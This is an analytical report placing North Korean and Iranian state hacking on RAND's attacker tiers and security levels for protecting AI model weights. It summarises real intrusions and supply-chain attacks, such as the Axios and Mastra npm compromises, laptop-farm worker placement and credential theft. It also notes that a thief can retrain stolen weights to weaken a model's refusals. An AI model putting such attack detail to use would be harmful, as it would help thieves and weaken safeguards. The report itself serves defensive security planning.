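# Where North Korea and Iran fall on the attacker scales used to set security for AI model weights

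## What do the attacker tiers and security levels measure?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that hold its abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions that use these numbers. Training the model on enormous datasets produces the weights, which developers then store as files. Anyone with a copy of those files has, for most purposes, the model.

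Developers and governments that worry about theft of model weights often set their security by naming the attacker it should stop. Attackers are ranked on a scale from amateurs to the strongest states' most important operations. North Korea and Iran are hard to place on this scale. Both have state cyber units, so they are not ordinary criminals, but neither clearly belongs to the small group of most capable nations.

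Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out a detailed version of the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation. Five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, classify attacks by the people, time, money and other resources behind them. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, classify defences, and each level should thwart attacks of the corresponding operational capacity.

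### What a thief gains and still needs

A company that offers its model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can filter questions about weapons, log suspicious use and close accounts. A thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines avoids these controls. The company can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. RAND (2024) concludes that once an attacker has the weights, abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible".

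The theft also saves the cost of making the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone rebuilding either model from scratch would need the computing power, the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method.

The first is computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. A token is a piece of a word, and three words take about four tokens. At that rate, $1 million pays for about 200 billion tokens. (The report also gives a cost of roughly $0.0065 per word, which must be a mistake for per thousand words.) These are 2024 prices for 2024 models, and a price per token doesn't show the fixed cost of machines with enough memory for a model whose weights can fill terabytes. Even with that cost, running a model is far cheaper than training one.

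The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but this is a weak barrier. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more employees need to know it. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares a model's weights with the techniques and design know-how behind it. An adversary can deploy stolen weights immediately, without further research. Only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe can use it, though a thief without them might sell it. The weights are therefore probably more useful to a state with few AI researchers and little hardware.

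Theft of this kind is also hard to undo. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The size of the files helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes are easier to watch and slower to move than a document. RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It does not cover tampering with a model, misuse through an ordinary account, or models whose developers publish the weights.

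### The five operational capacities

The definitions by Nevo and colleagues describe a reference team for each class. The table gives the substance of each one.

| Class and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access |
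| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
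| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades, and state resources |

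Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team it describes. The team is a benchmark for capability, so an attacker need not match its headcount. Twenty people with unusually good tools would belong in OC4 if they could do what its reference team of 100 does, including the parts that depend on a government's help.

From OC3 to OC4, the number of people and the budget both grow tenfold, so the budget per person stays at $100,000. OC4 adds the skills to recruit human sources and enter buildings, along with the help of a state. RAND's examples of that help are legal cover and the interception of communication infrastructure. A criminal group can hire more hackers, but it cannot easily obtain either of these. From OC4 to OC5, the number of people grows tenfold again while the budget grows a hundredfold, to $1 million per person, and the team has methods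 that outside specialists may not learn of for years.

The budgets cover a single operation and leave out much of what makes it possible. If a hundred people worked for a year on $10 million, most of the money would go on pay. Their tools, networks of hijacked computers and existing access to telecoms companies would have to come from the "vast infrastructure" in the definition, paid for earlier. RAND notes that states develop such capabilities once and use them many times, so the marginal cost of another attack is much lower than the full development cost. An agency's annual budget therefore cannot be compared directly with the $10 million or the $1 billion.

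OC3 is unusual in combining famous criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies with disgruntled employees who may have little technical skill but work on the research team. RAND grouped them because robust protection against each takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Reading the classes: operations and definitions

The classes rate operations, so the same attacker can appear in several of them. Under the definitions, a capable hacker group falls in OC2 when it attacks without a particular target or gives the job low priority, and an experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of addresses falls in OC1. The most capable nations carry out both the standard operations in OC4 and the handful of top-priority operations in OC5. Nevo and colleagues think each of these nations can run more than 100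 OC4 operations a year. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reporting that RAND cites, and these cannot all have been top priorities.

A sentence such as "Iran is an OC4 actor" can therefore mean that Iran has run an OC4 operation once, or that it can run them routinely. One well-documented intrusion may be enough to support the first claim, but the second needs a record of many. RAND's figure of 100 operations a year does not settle which meaning applies, because it describes what the top nations can do. It is not a minimum, so a state that manages only three such operations a year is still running OC4 operations.

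RAND also says that the title of each class is only an intuitive example and that the definition after it takes precedence. The title of OC3, for instance, mentions criminals and insiders but no states. An operation still fits OC3 if a government unit sends ten professionals after a target for a few months, spends less than $1 million and uses nothing that a well-equipped gang would lack. The report also words the OC4 title inconsistently, with "leading" cyber-capable institutions in the definition and "major" ones in the table of scores. North Korea or Iran might qualify as major more easily than as leading, so a reader who relied on the titles could place them differently depending on the page.

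The definitions don't name any countries. OC4 includes "many" of the leading state-sponsored groups and "many" foreign intelligence agencies, so some state groups may fall below it. Readers therefore have to judge where a particular state falls from the resources and conduct of its operations.

Such judgements will often be imprecise because RAND's scale combines several qualities into one ranking. Attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access, and a real one may be strong in some and weak in others. Each class also includes the capacities of all those below it, so a state with plenty of patient staff and full legal cover but mediocre technical methods does not fit any class exactly. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to find the one that "best fits" the details of the operation, then adjust their defences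 where the attacker they fear differs from it.

### The five security levels

Each security level takes its meaning from the attack it should withstand. The wording of the definitions grows more cautious towards the top:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target (OC2).
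- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions (OC5).

The words "likely" and "most" in the definition of SL4 mean that some standard operations will get through even if a company meets all of the level's requirements. A leading state can mount more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against one company. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the defense would succeed, not that success is likely.

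RAND also lists a benchmark for each level, the minimum set of concrete measures it estimates the level requires. Each benchmark includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 consists largely of what a company gets from modern commercial software and cloud providers. SL2 applies the industry's best practices throughout the organisation and keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. Measures to stop insiders begin at SL3, chiefly cutting the number of people with access and making the rest work through an interface that hinders copying. At SL4 the critical protections move from software into hardware. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

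A company can implement every measure in a level's benchmark and still not meet the level's definition. RAND presents the benchmarks as information for security teams and doesn't claim that they form a standard. The levels also don't specify which models need them, since that depends on what a model can do and who its owner expects to target it.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND built the scale largely from expert opinion. The report's methodology chapter lists 32 interviews (the conclusion gives 31): six with national security officials who specialise in information security, six with prominent figures from the security industry, eight with senior security staff and six with other senior staff from leading AI companies, four with independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two with specialists in insider threats. RAND also used academic papers, official documents, commercial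 security reports and press coverage.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from these sources, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier and seizing a data centre by military force. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that were not public.

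Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of operation. RAND showed them provisional scores, collected their objections and held workshops to debate the scores in person. It encouraged the experts to focus on scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It discarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

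Nevo and colleagues use scores from 1 to 5 to rate how likely one operation, using one vector against one target, is to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds only if the weakness exists at the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as much as inability. For example, an armed break-in scores 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, presumably partly because these attackers would be unwilling to attempt one.

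RAND's scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security. (Where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, RAND assumes that the victim has that defence.) An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Social engineering, which means tricking employees into helping an attack, scores 5 for OC3, so a strong criminal group has a better than 80 percent chance of fooling someone at a weakly defended company in a way that advances the theft. The group's chance of leaving with the weights may be lower, because a theft can take several steps. If it took three, each independent of the others and with an even chance of success, the theft would have a one in eight chance of succeeding.

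RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The effect is large even at the bottom of the scale. Ten independent attempts at 20 percent each give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a defender who catches the first will look for the second. Still, a score of 1 does not mean that success is close to impossible, although RAND calls such attacks "likely infeasible".

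That threshold helped decide what each security level contains. RAND generally placed the defence against an attack vector at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1. By this rule, defences against an armed break-in belong at SL4. Expert judgement and the need for overlapping protections also shaped what each level includes. A company that stops at SL3 lacks specific protection against attacks that scored 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4.

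The report contradicts itself about which actor each score describes. The note under the table of scores refers to a "single arbitrary actor" from each class, but in the guide to interpreting the scores, each one applies to the actor in the class most capable of that attack. The second reading is safer because RAND gave the experts the guide's definitions while they were scoring. The difference matters most for OC3, where the best briber and the best programmer are unlikely to be the same group. On the second reading, the OC3 column combines several attackers at their strongest, and any single criminal group would do worse than the column suggests.

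Some of the scores deserve more trust than others, because the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, physical entry and suppliers. They differed especially over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical emissions, and over access to large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed. North Korea and Iran raise questions mainly about the boundaries between OC3 and OC4 and between OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least settled for the tiers that matter most in placing these two states.

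RAND also thinks its assessments may be too low. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them. Placing a state by its public record risks underestimating it for the same reason. Known operations show only the minimum a state can do, and a careful state may be capable of much more.

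### The 2026 report on algorithmic insights

In a July 2026 report, RAND applied the framework to the know-how behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 report's five security levels and its definitions of OC1 to OC5, with the same headcounts, durations and budgets. They rename the security levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and add a parallel set for know-how, ISL1 to ISL5. A company may reasonably aim at different levels for the two, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its research.

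The scores in the new report cover 44 vectors for stealing know-how, six of them new. A different group of 20 experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which RAND then converted to a five-point scale. These scores do not replace the 2024 scores for weights. The original report marked seven of its 38 vectors, including social engineering and all five specific to AI, as liable to change very rapidly.

Some of the wording in the new report goes back to classing attackers by who they are. In the codebook RAND used to sort the experts' remarks, OC4 is "state-supported or advanced actors" and OC5 is "nation-state attacks", or attacks with a large commitment of resources. Taken literally, the OC4 label would put every North Korean and Iranian operation in at least OC4. The definitions reprinted in the same report take precedence over these labels, and they would not place every such operation that high.

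## Has anyone already ranked the two states?

RAND's 2024 report does not assign North Korea or Iran to any of its five attacker classes. It mentions both countries, and one passage about North Korea could be mistaken for a classification.

That passage lists several figures to show how heavily "highly resourced state actors" invest in hacking, and North Korea appears there alongside the United States and China. The next paragraph equates highly resourced state operations with OC5, so a reader could conclude from the two paragraphs that RAND puts North Korea in the top class.

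| Country | Figure | What it measures | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 231 | Cyber operations by spy agencies | 2011 |
| United States | At least $3.7 billion, plus $2.6 billion for training | Defense Department budget for cyber operations | 2020 |
| China | More than 175,000 | Hackers, as implied by the director of the FBI | 2023 |
| North Korea | $400 million to $800 million | Alleged spending on cyber operations | 2015 |

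The list is not a ranking. Its figures variously count operations, dollars and people, and come from years as far apart as 2011 and 2023. It also omits Iran.

The North Korean figure is also weak evidence. RAND qualifies it with "allegedly" and cites a May 2015 BBC News report about a defector's warnings. The allegation is that cyber operations take 10 to 20 percent of the military budget. The dollar range matches those percentages if the military budget is about $4 billion, so it probably isn't a separate estimate.

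Even if the figure is right, it does not put North Korea in OC5. The reference operation for that class costs up to $1 billion over several years. Spread over four years, $1 billion would be $250 million a year, or 31 to 63 percent of what North Korea allegedly spends on hacking. A government might spend that much on one overriding target, but it would have much less left for anything else.

An operation can also exceed OC4 without reaching that size. One with 300 people and $50 million would have several times the resources of OC4's reference team, and the alleged budget could cover it. North Korean programmers presumably cost their government far less than American ones would, so the budget may pay for a larger operation than the dollar amount suggests. But OC5 also requires expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and we can't tell from a spending figure whether North Korea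 has that.

### The two states in RAND's catalogue of attacks

RAND's appendix gives real examples of the attack vectors, and Iran appears most clearly as an attacker in the hack of the Sands casino company. The intruders entered through a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials with the tool mimikatz, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. RAND doesn't identify the intruders in its description, and only the title of the 2014 news article cited in its endnote calls them Iranian.

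Elsewhere, RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The attack on it, known as Stuxnet, used at least four zero-days and, according to press reports that RAND cites, several front companies and a mechanic who plugged in a USB device. The example is useful evidence of the attackers' capabilities but provides almost no evidence of Iran's own ability to attack others.

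In a third case, in 2011, someone broke into DigiNotar, a certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites). The intruder issued false certificates, and the attack exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. The choice of victims suggests that the attacker wanted to monitor Iranians, but RAND names no attacker, and the victims' nationality alone doesn't prove that the Iranian state was responsible.

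Even if it was, the case wouldn't settle Iran's class. RAND classifies it as access to secret material that undermines a protocol, and describes this vector as "likely only available to very well-resourced attackers". But RAND rates the vector's feasibility at 2, a 20 to 40 percent chance, for both OC3 and OC4. A success of this kind therefore does little to distinguish a strong criminal group from a standard state operation.

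RAND's appendix includes two attacks that the US government has blamed on North Korea: the 2014 hack of Sony and the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND uses them to illustrate password guessing and the exploitation of widely used software, and does not name the attacker in either case.

The appendix couldn't serve as a ranking even if RAND had named every attacker, because RAND needed only one good example of each method, whoever was behind the attack. Its examples of candidate placement, which means getting an attacker's own agent hired by the target, involve agents who worked for the Soviet Union and one engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. The absence of North Korea and Iran from those examples is not evidence that either state avoids the method.

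### What the lead author has said

Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, was asked who might try to steal weights in an August 2024 podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He went through the five classes and gave Russia and China as examples of states with many groups working at the OC4 level. He did not mention North Korea or Iran in that answer.

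He did offer a general rule: "For most countries, OC4 is the height of what they can do."

The rule more plausibly means that few countries can go beyond OC4, however hard they try, than that most can reach it. Nevo can hardly have meant that most governments could put a hundred specialists on a single target for a year. Placing North Korea or Iran in OC5 therefore requires evidence that it is one of the exceptions, and placing either in OC4 still requires evidence that it can reach that level.

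Nevo called OC4 the "quantity-over-quality" part of a very capable state's work, in which the goal is important but getting caught is "not that terrible". For a less capable state, the same operation might be the best it can manage. Two states could therefore send equally strong teams after an AI company, one as a routine operation and the other as a national priority. The company would need the same defences against either team, but it should expect the first state to try more often.

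Defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year, but Nevo described "huge uncertainty" about OC4 and OC5. Some of the experts his team consulted thought that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thought that known cases disproved the first view and that the second was somewhat overstated, since countries are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. This much disagreement about the strongest states leaves experts without a firm reference point for placing weaker ones.

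### Why a national ranking can't be converted directly

A general ranking of countries by cyber power would be a poor substitute for a placement on RAND's scale. Cyber power can also include the security of a country's own networks, its laws and its technology industry, and most of these do nothing to help a team steal model weights from a foreign company.

Suppose an index scores countries out of ten for attack, defence, regulation and industry, and weights the four equally. A country that scores 8 for attack and 2, 1 and 1 for the rest averages 3. A country that scores 3 for attack and 8 for everything else averages 6.75. The second ranks far higher, although an AI company should worry about the first. An isolated or heavily sanctioned state with a well-funded hacking programme could easily have scores like the first country's.

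A state's domestic security industry still matters somewhat, though. RAND thinks that a state with a large community of security researchers could fairly easily pass a law that gives it early access to the flaws they find, as China has done. A state without such a community would have to obtain the information covertly. Nevo said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that a sufficiently capable attacker could break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to software companies. So a state with a small industry couldn't get a large stock of zero-days through such a law, but it could still steal one if its hackers were good enough.

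The state resources in OC4's definition are just as uneven. Almost any government can promise its hackers that they won't be prosecuted at home, but intercepting communications is more useful to a state whose territory or companies carry other countries' traffic. Two governments with "access to state resources" may therefore get very different help from them against an American AI company.

Even a ranking based only on attacking ability wouldn't show which of RAND's classes a country's operations belong in. A ranking shows which country is ahead, but not by how much, while RAND's classes describe absolute amounts of people, time, money and skill. If every country doubled its capabilities, the ranking would stay the same, but some of their operations would move up a class. Being in the third tier of a ranking therefore doesn't make a country an OC3 attacker.

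National totals can also obscure how good a state's best team is. An AI company has to withstand the particular operation sent against it, and a country with few good hackers might assign them all to it. The totals are also a poor measure of willingness, which RAND includes in its feasibility scores. A government with little trade or goodwill left to lose may accept risks that a stronger one would avoid.

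Official threat assessments are more relevant because they cover what foreign governments could do to particular targets. RAND cites the US intelligence community's February 2023 estimate that multiple foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. RAND concludes that the security requirements and resources in those sectors are not enough to keep foreign nations out consistently.

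An assessment that a state can disrupt infrastructure depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's ability. An OC3 operation may be enough to break into a weakly protected utility, and disrupting a service is a different task from copying terabytes of weights unnoticed. The assessment would support placing the state in OC4 only if it also showed that the target was well defended, or that the operation needed people and state help beyond the reach of a criminal group.

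## Which tier fits North Korea's operations?

North Korea's hackers work for the state, but much of what they do looks like ordinary crime. They steal cryptocurrency, slip malware into free software and take remote jobs under other people's names. A North Korean operation is therefore evidence that the country belongs in OC4 only if OC3's reference team, ten professionals with several months and $1 million, could not have carried it out.

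### The main units and the evidence for naming them

The Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence organisation that reports directly to Kim Jong Un, runs North Korea's clandestine operations abroad. *The Offline Turn*, an August 2026 newsletter review by cyberwarrior76, places espionage, theft and remote-work fraud under one chain of command.

The FBI, Japan's National Police Agency and other American, Japanese, Australian and German agencies describe part of this structure differently. Their joint advisory places one hacking group and some of the remote workers under the 313 General Bureau, part of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m*. The agencies probably had intelligence that a newsletter writer did not, so their version is safer to rely on.

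Security companies seldom know which office an intruder works for, so they group intrusions that share tools, servers and habits. Each company gives its groups its own names. The other names in the table overlap with the first but aren't exact synonyms.

| Group | Other names | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | A broad name that often covers several groups | Espionage and theft |
| TraderTraitor | Jade Sleet | Large cryptocurrency thefts, often through developers or suppliers |
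| Sapphire Sleet | UNC1069, BlueNoroff, Stardust Chollima | Cryptocurrency theft, recently through tampered software packages |
| Kimsuky | Emerald Sleet | Espionage against diplomats, military bodies and policy specialists |
| WaterPlum | Contagious Interview | Fake job interviews that infect developers' computers |

Some attributions are much firmer than others. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the 2025 theft from the Bybit exchange, and the agencies behind the joint advisory blamed WaterPlum for a campaign against software developers. Google and Microsoft each linked the 2026 tampering with Axios, a popular programming library, to overlapping North Korean groups. Other attributions depend on one company's judgement. The published link between North Korea and an August 2026 attack on users of the Rust programming language is that the servers and network traffic overlapped with those of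 earlier attacks.

### People and money

Writers on North Korea often put its cyber workforce at about 12,000 people, or 30,000 if they include research organisations. They usually cite a 2026 study by the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, but cyberwarrior76 could not confirm the numbers in it. If the lower number is roughly right, a tenth of the workforce could fill a dozen OC4 teams at once.

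However, such a headcount would include many people who only run simple scams. cyberwarrior76 describes a workforce with a great many computer-literate people but few elite developers, so a shortage of specialists may limit North Korea long before total headcount does.

Some evidence suggests that North Korea divides research and attacks between separate units. The security firm DTEX reported that Research Center 227 opened in Pyongyang in March 2025 with about ninety computer specialists. Its task is to develop methods for the units that carry out attacks, including ways to automate the exploitation of software flaws. Its staff is nearly as large as OC4's reference team, but it serves many operations, so its size is weak evidence of how large any one of them is. This account depends mainly on DTEX and one news outlet.

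*Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a commentary by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the work involved in the thefts: researching the target, creating fake developer profiles, emailing individual engineers, moving through the victim's network, extracting cryptographic keys and laundering money. This takes a wider range of skills than ten hackers would normally have. But a criminal gang can buy some of these services, and laundering is of no use to someone who wants to steal model weights.

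Financial comparisons usually start with the $400 million to $800 million a year that RAND cites for North Korea's cyber operations. At OC4's ceiling of $10 million per operation, that would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year. RAND thinks each of the most capable nations can run more than 100, so North Korea would rank below them but still be able to run OC4 operations routinely.

That result depends on a claim by Kim Heung-kwang, the defector in the BBC's 2015 report, who had left North Korea in 2004. It also assumes that the whole budget goes to operations of this size, but the same money would have to cover training, shared infrastructure and many cheap attacks. A quarter of the budget would fund 10 to 20 OC4 operations a year. Low wages would raise that number, since a North Korean team presumably costs much less than a Western team of the same size.

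A better public estimate of spending is hard to find, but there is better evidence of income. Recorded Future cites the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, an international group that took over the work of a UN panel after a Russian veto in 2024. The team counted more than 40 thefts from cryptocurrency companies between January 2024 and September 2025, totaling $2.8 billion, or about $1.6 billion a year. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 alone above $2 billion.

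Much of the stolen money goes to weapons programmes, so the total is not a hacking budget, but it does indicate what an operation can be worth. Excluding the $1.5 billion from Bybit, the heists brought in about $1.3 billion, or roughly $33 million each. At that average, a $10 million operation would break even with about a three-in-ten chance of success. North Korea therefore has the means and a commercial reason to mount operations with OC4 budgets, although no published accounts show that it has spent that much on one. The proceeds are not evidence of high spending, because a cheaper theft would be more profitable.

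### Zero-days

RAND treats finding individual zero-days and having direct access to them at scale as separate attack vectors. Access at scale would be much stronger evidence of a leading state.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. They attributed none to North Korea, compared with five in 2024.

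| Zero-days that Google attributed to | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean state groups | 5 | 0 |
| Chinese espionage groups | About 5 | At least 10 |
| Financially motivated groups | 5 | 9 |

North Korea used roughly as many zero-days as China in 2024, but fewer than criminal groups in 2025. Neither year's count separates OC3 from OC4, because even in 2024 criminals used as many as North Korea did. The five zero-days North Korea used in 2024 show that its groups can obtain unknown flaws and are prepared to use them, but not that they have a large stock.

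The fall to zero is hard to interpret. Charrier and colleagues count only zero-days that were detected and disclosed, and they could not attribute every case. North Korean groups may have hidden their work better in 2025. They may also have needed expensive flaws less, since tricking developers into running a file was working well. The count also gives a simple flaw in an office appliance the same weight as a difficult attack on a phone.

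It is unclear whether a later espionage campaign by Lazarus used a zero-day. According to IT-Online's *Lazarus rises again with new threat campaign* (2026), researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that Lazarus had probably infected visitors to fake websites through CrossWeb EX, a security program that many South Koreans use, possibly by exploiting a flaw in it. An advisory had already confirmed a vulnerability in financial security software of this kind, so the flaw may already have been known.

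### Supply-chain attacks

North Korea's record is stronger in attacks that reach victims through software they trust. In March 2023, attackers sent customers of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, a tampered version of its desktop application. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for 3CX, traced the intrusion to an employee who had installed X_TRADER, a discontinued trading program that the attackers had backdoored after breaking into its maker. Mandiant suspected a North Korean group and said it had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

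This took more than opportunism, because the group had to keep its access to two companies hidden and add malicious code to their products without breaking them. Luck may have played a part, though, as the attackers could hardly have known which companies' employees would install an old trading program. Their next step is better evidence of skill, since they recognised the value of 3CX and adapted to it.

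A newer attack began on 16 June 2026 against Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The attackers took over the account of someone who could publish Mastra's packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with "high confidence", citing servers and methods that the group had used before.

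They then published a package called easy-day-js, an imitation of the widely used dayjs. The first version was harmless. The second, published about 18 hours later, contained a program that ran automatically on installation and downloaded more malware. Nineteen minutes after that, new versions of Mastra's packages that required easy-day-js began to appear. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 141 tampered packages in 45 minutes. Anyone who installed one of them could be infected without running Mastra.

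The malware copied browser histories, listed the programs on each computer and checked for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. On machines that interested them, the operators took control by hand, installed a second backdoor and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a system folder. Microsoft also saw them add a hidden service that started with the computer and ran with the highest level of access. Mastra's users build AI products, so the operation could have given the group a way into AI companies, but the list of wallets suggests the group was looking for money.

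An earlier attack had already affected an AI company. On 31 March 2026, someone added a malicious dependency to Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. Google's *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributed the attack to UNC1069, which overlaps with Sapphire Sleet. The malware was an updated version of a backdoor UNC1069 had used before, and the attackers had connected to their server through a VPN node the group had also used.

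The malicious versions were available for about three hours. The library is normally downloaded nearly 1.8 million times in that span, though many of those downloads are of older versions. Confirmed infections were far fewer. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Huntress found 135 affected machines. The cloud security company Wiz saw the malicious version run in 3 percent of affected environments.

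OpenAI was among the companies that ran the tampered version of Axios. An automated process that signed OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded it while the process had access to a signing certificate, which computers use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the order in which the steps ran that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property.

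This is the closest public link between a North Korean operation and a leading AI developer, but nothing suggests that the attackers chose OpenAI. They tampered with a library that much of the software industry uses, and OpenAI's process happened to fetch it during the three hours when the tampered version was available. The incident shows that North Korean code can run inside an AI company's build systems, at least briefly. An attacker who wanted weights would still have had to find a path from there to the servers that hold them.

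A similar attack followed on 20 August. Malicious versions of three Rust packages, including the popular arrayref, ran a backdoor on any computer that compiled them. The attacker also withdrew the most recent genuine versions, presumably to steer users towards the bad one, according to *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026), a report for the Rust project's security team. The malware looked for saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' secrets, according to *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026). Wiz's *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* reports that the servers overlapped with those in the Mastra and Axios attacks. The attribution to North Korea is weaker than the one for Mastra, since overlapping infrastructure does not by itself prove who was using it.

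A strong criminal group could probably have carried out any one of the 2026 attacks on its own. Taking over a maintainer's account and publishing a lookalike package does not need 100 people or $10 million. Larsen and colleagues point out that another group, TeamPCP, poisoned several software projects in the same weeks as the Axios attack and used the stolen data for extortion. One of its targets was LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models and has 95 million downloads a month.

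The repeated attacks are better evidence of North Korea's tier than any single attack. Microsoft and Google connect the Axios and Mastra operations to overlapping groups, and the Rust attack may be a third within five months. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, ties further open-source compromises to the group behind the Axios attack and regards the pattern as financially motivated, because compromising one popular package can give access to thousands of networks. A team that can sustain these attacks while other North Korean units run their own campaigns has infrastructure and staff that outlast each operation. That fits OC4 better than OC3, although this is a judgement about the programme and only indirectly about what one operation could do.

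### Workers under false identities

North Korea practises candidate placement on a scale that no other country is publicly known to match, mainly through remote jobs in information technology.

A worker applies under a stolen or invented identity. An employer that hires the worker sends a laptop to an address where a paid helper keeps it running, often alongside many others. The worker then controls the laptop from abroad. Investigators call these addresses laptop farms. The helpers may also supply identity documents, bank accounts and rented servers that hide the worker's location.

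In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that allegedly placed workers at more than 100 American companies using the identities of more than 80 Americans. According to the indictment, someone abroad used this access to reach export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The contractor did not develop leading AI models, but the case shows that a worker placed to earn wages can also provide access to sensitive technology.

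The next month, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme had affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. That averages about $55,000 per company, which looks like salaries rather than proceeds from stolen secrets.

More recent evidence connects the workers to the hackers. The joint advisory says some WaterPlum members also work as North Korean IT workers, and that both groups used the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms and apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. Japanese authorities dismantled a laptop farm in Japan for the first time. Some workers did damage once inside. Infosecurity Magazine mentions one who published a company's source code in a dispute over payment.

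None of these accounts describes a North Korean worker inside a company that trains the most advanced AI models. But WaterPlum's members posed as recruiters, often for AI or cryptocurrency companies, and asked developers to run files as part of an interview.

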